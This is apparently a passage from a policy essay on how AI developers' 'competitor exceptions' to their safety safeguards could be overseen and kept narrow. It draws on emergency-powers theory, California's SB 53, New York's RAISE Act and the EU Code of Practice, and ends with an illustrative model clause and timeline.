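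The best reply is that a government's veto can be useful even if the government doesn't use it reliably. If a developer also needs approval from a verifier and an independent trust, a government that always approves does no harm except to make the decision look more respectable. The next government may be stricter. Unlike a chief executive, ministers also have to defend their decisions to voters and, in many countries, to courts that can ask for reasons, as Germany's constitutional court did over the ECB's bond purchases.

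### A joint industry body

Developers could also decide together. They know the technology, and a shared decision would stop them from loosening their safeguards one after another, each citing the last. But they might all agree to loosen at the same time, since every developer would save money and the public would bear most of the added risk. A developer might also refuse a rival's honest request just to hold the rival back.

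Competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act in the United States forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar ban but exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers. A joint decision to delay or restrict products could fall under either. Good intentions are a weak defence in America. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

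Legislators can change this, and the US Defense Production Act offers a template. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under those agreements. The Attorney General must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic. Critics suspect that the industry wants a much broader licence. One blog post, POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), accuses Amodei of using his September essay to seek an antitrust waiver for the leading companies. A narrow exemption could address that worry by covering the exchange of safety evidence and decisions to keep safeguards in place, but not joint decisions to loosen them.

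Industry bodies do better as inspectors. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from one plant to examine another. The companies had reason to be strict with one another because a second accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. AI developers have the same reason if a disaster at one would bring harsh regulation on all of them. However, the nuclear inspectors worked alongside a federal regulator that could shut down a plant.

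### Separating the declaration from the power

Constitutional theorists have long dealt with a similar conflict of interest. In the Roman republic, the Senate would call for a dictator in an emergency and one of the consuls would name him, for no more than six months. The dictator was not supposed to be the one who declared the need for his own power. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), Clinton Rossiter stated the general principle that the person who exercises emergency rule should not be the one who decides to begin or end it.

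US emergency law shows what can happen without this separation. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency, gains special powers from the declaration and can renew the emergency every year. Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto the resolution. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

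Rossiter's principle also applies to competitor exceptions, although a developer that invokes one gains freedom rather than power. The developer should be able to request the exception and supply evidence, as the better-informed party does in Halac and Yared's model. A verifier that the developer does not pay directly should check whether the rival's safeguards are worse. People with no financial stake should then decide whether loosening the developer's safeguards would add meaningful risk, and a government should be able to refuse the request. The chief executive could still tighten safeguards at any time without approval.

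According to Anthropic's own policy, the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Until governments set up such oversight, the policy suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of the work through voluntary schemes.

Separation works only if the two sides are independent in practice. Sulla and Julius Caesar, backed by armies, kept the Roman title of dictator but removed its limits. A company can similarly escape its limits by choosing friendly reviewers or withholding information from them. Formal independence therefore has to come with control over appointments, pay and access to evidence.

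### Ackerman's rising majorities

Separating the roles does not stop a frightened or inattentive body from approving an exception repeatedly. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind. The executive could act alone for a week or two. After that, emergency powers would lapse unless a majority of the legislature approved them for two months. The next two months would require 60 per cent, the following two 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent.

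The threshold rises because Ackerman expects panic to fade. At first, a simple majority of legislators should be enough to act. After half a year, the state of emergency should end if more than a fifth of them think the emergency is over. He also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the people with the strongest motive to find abuses would see the evidence. South Africa's constitution has a similar rule with only two steps. A simple majority can extend a state of emergency once, and every later extension needs 60 per cent.

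American votes after the attacks of September 2001 suggest that the ladder would constrain legislators little at first and more later. The Senate passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, by 98 votes to 1, enough to meet any of the ladder's thresholds. In December 2005 the House of Representatives voted to renew the act's expiring provisions by 251 to 174, or 59 per cent, which would have failed even the 60 per cent test. The Senate still approved them with 89 votes in 2006. These were votes on ordinary laws, so members might have voted differently under the ladder.

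The obvious objection is that a minority could end an exception while the danger is still real. This is a serious worry for terrorism, the case Ackerman wrote about, but less so for a competitor exception. When a competitor exception ends, the developer goes back to stronger safeguards, which may lose it customers but exposes the public to little risk.

Ackerman's rising majorities work less well in a small group. On a panel of five, a simple majority and 60 per cent both require three votes, while 70 and 80 per cent both require four, so his four thresholds become two. More important, a legislature contains an opposition that wants to win the next election, while a company's directors usually want the same things. If the chief executive effectively picks all five members, a unanimous vote proves little. Rising majorities would be more useful on a panel whose members come from different institutions,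 such as the company's trust, a regulator and an independent scientific body.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined a law for leading developers that would move some of these decisions outside the company. It would include mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and measures to pace development as a whole. The government could block training it judged too risky. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help create the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the speed limit the essay's most novel idea and expects Washington to be occupied in 2027 with who writes and enforces the rules.

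Under such a law, a developer could no longer use the competitor exception to allow itself what the law forbids. And if every American developer had to meet the same minimum, fewer of them could invoke the exception by pointing to a careless domestic rival.

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) calls the proposals' reception outside Anthropic chilly. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described them as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf had made a similar complaint about the September essay, which he saw as a call for the government to require everyone to run the tests Anthropic already ran. He did not think Amodei was insincere, but warned that a company winning the race would revise its proposals when they got in its way.

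It is fair to suspect a company that helps write its own regulations, but a rule that favours Anthropic can still bind it, and the company would find a law harder to revise than its own policy. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei himself warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. The charge of regulatory capture would be strongest if the law let developers choose their evaluators or define the thresholds, so those details deserve more attention than Amodei's motives.

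Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Stanton writes that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, and that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 with voters unhappy about AI. The Democrats may still face resistance from the White House.

Lifland makes the opposite criticism, that the plan relies too much on slowing down at home. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This is a competitor exception for a whole country, in which the government would judge China's intentions from its own intelligence and no higher authority could check the finding or refuse permission. Under the naval treaty of 1936, Britain, France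 and the United States at least had to consult one another before they built bigger ships.

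## How could an exception be kept narrow and temporary?

Even independent trustees need to know which requests to accept, how far a developer may loosen its safeguards and when it must restore them. A competitor exception could settle these points in advance with five features: a trigger that others can check, a floor for safeguards, a deterrent to invoking the exception, an expiry date and a defined return to the rule. None of the AI exceptions described so far has all five. OpenAI's comes closest, with a trigger, a floor that depends on the rival and a public acknowledgement.

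### A trigger others can check

The developer would have to write down what kind of rival model can trigger the exception, which test it must fail and by how much. For a public chatbot, an outside evaluator could keep a secret set of dangerous requests and count how many get a usable answer. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the answers could help somebody build a weapon, because broken filters on a weak model do little harm.

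The trigger should be a failure of the rival's safeguards, not the developer's loss of customers, which can have many other causes. The test also has to be large enough to avoid false alarms. Suppose the trigger is that the rival's filters let through at least half of the test requests, and the true share is 30 per cent. A test of 20 requests would set off the trigger by chance about 5 per cent of the time, while a test of 200 would almost never do so.

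A developer could keep commissioning tests until one gave the result it wanted, so the evaluator should publish every result. The exception would also have to exclude models that a rival uses only internally, unless the rival gives evaluators access to them.

### A floor under the safeguards

A fixed floor is a minimum level of protection that a developer maintains however careless its rivals are. Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing protections against simple biological weapons is an example. A developer would need separate floors for filters, monitoring and security, because under a single combined floor it could strengthen whichever was cheapest and neglect the others.

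The safety floor is better defined by how often a persistent attacker succeeds than by the share of dangerous requests that filters stop, because that share can make the protection look stronger than it is. If filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. If the filters stop 95 per cent, the chance is about 64 per cent.

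Safeguards can also fall below the floor without anyone loosening them, because attackers find new methods. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for simple biological weapons but doesn't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt. A developer using an exception would have to retest its filters against the latest attacks and tighten them if they no longer met the floor.

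### A cost of invocation

A public admission does some harm to the developer's reputation but lets it keep the profit from loosening, so the rules could also require it to give up that profit. In the earlier example, loosening the filters earned a developer $1 billion and cost it an expected $0.5 billion from the added chance of disaster. If it had to pay the $1 billion into a fund for independent testing, it would be $0.5 billion worse off and would not ask for the exception. It would ask only if it thought the added danger was close to zero and had another reason for loosening, such as helping legitimate researchers.

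This payment would be hard to calculate, because nobody can observe what the developer would have earned with the old filters. Keeping customers away from a rival may also be worth more to the developer than the immediate revenue. The developer must owe the same payment if it amends the policy or counts the rival's model in an ordinary risk assessment, or it will use those routes instead.

### An expiry date

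If an exception has an expiry date, the old safeguards return unless somebody acts to extend it. The Fed's leverage-ratio relief expired this way in 2021. A developer could build the date into its software so that the looser settings stop working automatically.

The exception has to last longer than a renewal review takes. If reviewers need 30 days, a developer with a 30-day exception would have to request renewal on the first day, before there was any evidence about the looser filters to review. A 60-day exception would give reviewers a month of evidence.

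An expiry date fails most obviously when the exception is renewed repeatedly, which is a particular risk once customers have built products that depend on the looser settings. A limit on renewals helps only if the developer can't let one exception lapse and immediately invoke another in response to the same rival model.

### Returning to the rule

To define how the exception ends, the developer would have to specify which safeguards it will restore and what would trigger their return. It would also have to keep the old filters working and retest them before relying on them. If two developers have each loosened safeguards in response to the other, each may wait for the other to restore them first. A fixed date for restoring them avoids this, provided it applies whatever the other developer does.

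A rival's advance may be permanent. If a rival publishes a dangerous model's weights, people will still have copies when the exception expires. Restoring strict filters could then block legitimate researchers while keeping very little from anyone else.

In that case, the developer should use the exception while it prepares an amendment. It would have to defend a new permanent requirement, assuming that the rival's model will remain available. The public loses the old rule, but it can judge the new one openly rather than see a temporary measure renewed every two months. The amendment should also cover only the danger that has changed. For example, a public model that helps novices make known pathogens would not justify relaxing filters against new ones.

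### Loosening that can and cannot be undone

The developer's own choices may be irreversible too. A company that hosts a model on computers it controls can restore stricter filters within hours or cut off a user. But once it has published the weights, anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards.

| Change | What the developer can restore | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
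| Weaker filters on a hosted model, for vetted users | The filters, and control over who has access | Answers already given to known users |
| Weaker filters on a hosted model, for everyone | The filters | Answers already given, often to people it can't identify |
| Weaker security for the weights | The security | Any theft in the meantime |
| Published weights | Nothing on copies that others hold | Every copy |

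Even hosted access is only partly reversible, since a terrorist who gets useful instructions during a 60-day exception keeps them afterwards. The expiry date limits how many people can get such instructions, but it has no effect once the model's weights are public, so a temporary exception should never permit their publication. Weaker security is nearly as bad, because a thief who copies the weights once can keep using them after the exception ends.

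Publishing weights can also make other developers' exceptions permanent. If one company cites a careless rival to justify publishing its own weights, every other developer can then cite that company, and none of them can expect the trigger to go away.

A developer may still have a good marginal-risk case for publishing a weak model when people can already download a stronger one. But in making that case, it should acknowledge that the release would be permanent.

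### What California and New York require

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

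The law neither lists a competitor's conduct as a justification nor rules it out. A developer could therefore weaken its framework, cite a careless rival as the reason and still meet the 30-day deadline. It could also write a competitor exception into the framework beforehand. Using the exception would then count as following the framework, and the developer would not have to justify a change because the text would be the same. The attorney general could still enforce the exception's conditions, so skipping a promised test or notice would be a violation.

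Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that, under the law, companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is fair, but a developer can still abandon a safeguard publicly. The maximum fine is also small. At $1 million, it would be a thousandth of the gain for the developer that stood to earn $1 billion from weaker filters.

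SB 53 does block one form of the marginal-risk argument. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition leaves out risks from information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if the source is something other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. (If somebody had posted the chatbot's answers on a public website, the position would be less clear.)

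New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same 30-day rule and treats information from other AI models the same way. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both are a tenth of the amounts in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

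The New York act has no competitor exception either. It preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, company or factor caused a harm. A developer could use that right to blame a rival after a disaster, but the right doesn't let it loosen safeguards beforehand. The act also lets a new state office require additional reports to promote safety and transparency. The office could probably require developers to report every use of an exception.

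### What the EU Code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more of companies that sign its safety chapter. They commit to going ahead with a model only if they have judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them and include a safety margin.

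Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, because companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including through recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Signatories must record how and why they change their frameworks, and give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving a change. They must also keep the framework state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept. One careless rival shouldn't lower that standard, although the standard could fall if the whole industry became less careful.

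The order of events also matters. If a signatory deliberately changes a model on the market in a way that undermines its earlier argument that the risk was acceptable, it must complete a new assessment before making the change available. But California's 30-day period starts after the framework has changed.

The Code could also help developers return to the rule. Signatories must list foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold, and update their report if one of them occurs. A developer whose case relied on a rival's filters being broken could list the repair of those filters as such a condition.

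The Code has no general competitor exception, but one exemption depends on what others have released. A model needs none of the Code's protections against theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, includes the same exemption. Outsiders can check this trigger by testing the downloadable model. A thief also gains little by stealing a weaker model than the one already available. The exemption has no expiry date, but the published weights also remain available.

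Signatories also have lighter duties for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". They must know the reference model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer therefore can't reduce its paperwork by citing a reckless model.

Developers still have some room to argue from a rival's conduct. The Code's definition of biological and chemical risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, but it doesn't set a date for comparison. A developer could claim that a rival's chatbot had already lowered those barriers, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether to accept that.

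### OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance frameworks

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework contains the competitor exception. The company wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws such as California's and with the EU Code.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with the law |
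| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident |
| Competitor exception | Yes, in section 4.3 | None |
| If the risk is too high | OpenAI needs adequate safeguards, which it may adjust under the exception | OpenAI does not deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk" |

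The two documents are compatible if the exception relaxes only the safeguards that go beyond what the legal framework requires. In the earlier example, OpenAI moved from filters that withstand a month of expert attack to filters that withstand a week. If a week is just enough to make the risk acceptable under the legal framework, OpenAI could cite a careless rival to justify weakening its filters to that level, but no further.

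But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, so the floor may be weaker than it looks. Its voluntary framework uses almost the same phrase, "sufficiently minimize", and lets advisers consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they apply it. The legal framework also lists market analyses as a source for risk assessments. Its middle tier for cyberattacks covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks", and a rival's release could remove some of those first. The equivalent tier for biological weapons is firmer because it keeps the fixed 2021 baseline.

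Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it covers safeguards, incident response, and risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. The article does not make clear whether the framework has a competitor exception.

The marginal-risk argument in Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't establish what Anthropic may do under its compliance framework, which California can enforce. The scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats, and leaves California's lower threshold to the compliance framework.

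### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any developer's framework. Its numbers are invented.

1. The developer may request an exception if an outside evaluator confirms that a rival's public model has a dangerous capability covered by this framework. In two tests at least seven days apart, the rival's filters must also stop fewer than half of 200 dangerous requests.
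2. The exception applies only to filters on hosted models, for vetted users. It never permits weaker security or the publication of weights.
3. With the looser filters, no more than one in 20 expert attackers may obtain complete instructions for a weapon within a week.
4. Trustees with no financial stake must approve the request, and a government agency has 14 days from the request to refuse it.
5. Before loosening anything, the developer publishes the evidence, the expected added risk and the names of those who approved. It pays any extra revenue into a fund for independent testing.
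6. The exception ends after 60 days, or within three days of the evaluator finding that the rival has repaired or withdrawn its model. The trustees may renew it once, for 60 days, after a new test and on the same terms.
7. The old filters then return automatically, and the evaluator tests them within seven days. The developer can't invoke the clause again over the same rival model. Any amendment that weakens these filters or this clause needs the same approval and notice.

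Suppose that a rival releases the chatbot described earlier, which helps novices make a known pathogen.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A security researcher reports that users can get past the rival's filters by rewording their requests. The developer changes nothing. |
| 2 | The developer asks the evaluator to investigate, and warns the rival and the government. |
| 6 | The evaluator confirms that the instructions would help a novice. The rival's filters stop 58 of 200 requests. |
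| 13 | They stop 64 of 200 in a second test, which meets the trigger. The developer submits its request. |
| 20 | The trustees approve looser filters for vetted laboratories. |
| 27 | The government's 14 days end without a refusal. The developer publishes its notice and loosens the filters. |
| 48 | In a retest, five of 40 expert attackers succeed with a new method, when the floor allows two. The developer tightens the filters the next day. |
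| 73 | The evaluator tests the rival again. If the rival has repaired its filters, the exception ends by day 76. If not, the developer may request renewal. |
| 87 | The exception expires, unless the trustees and the government have allowed a renewal until day 147. |
| 94 | If there was no renewal, the evaluator has finished testing the restored filters. |

The developer and legitimate researchers wait almost four weeks, which gives the rival time to repair its filters. If the rival repaired them on day 10, it would pass the second test and the exception would never begin. If the rival published the chatbot's weights instead, the developer would have until day 147 at the latest to propose a permanent amendment or go back to its old filters.

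The clause would restrain the developer very little if it were in a voluntary policy, because executives could replace the policy overnight. If the developer put the clause in the framework that California requires it to follow, breaking the clause's conditions could lead to a fine. But the developer might still delete the whole clause, pay at most a small fine for ignoring the amendment procedure, and publish its reasons within 30 days. Preventing this would take a stricter law or a binding agreement with an outside party.
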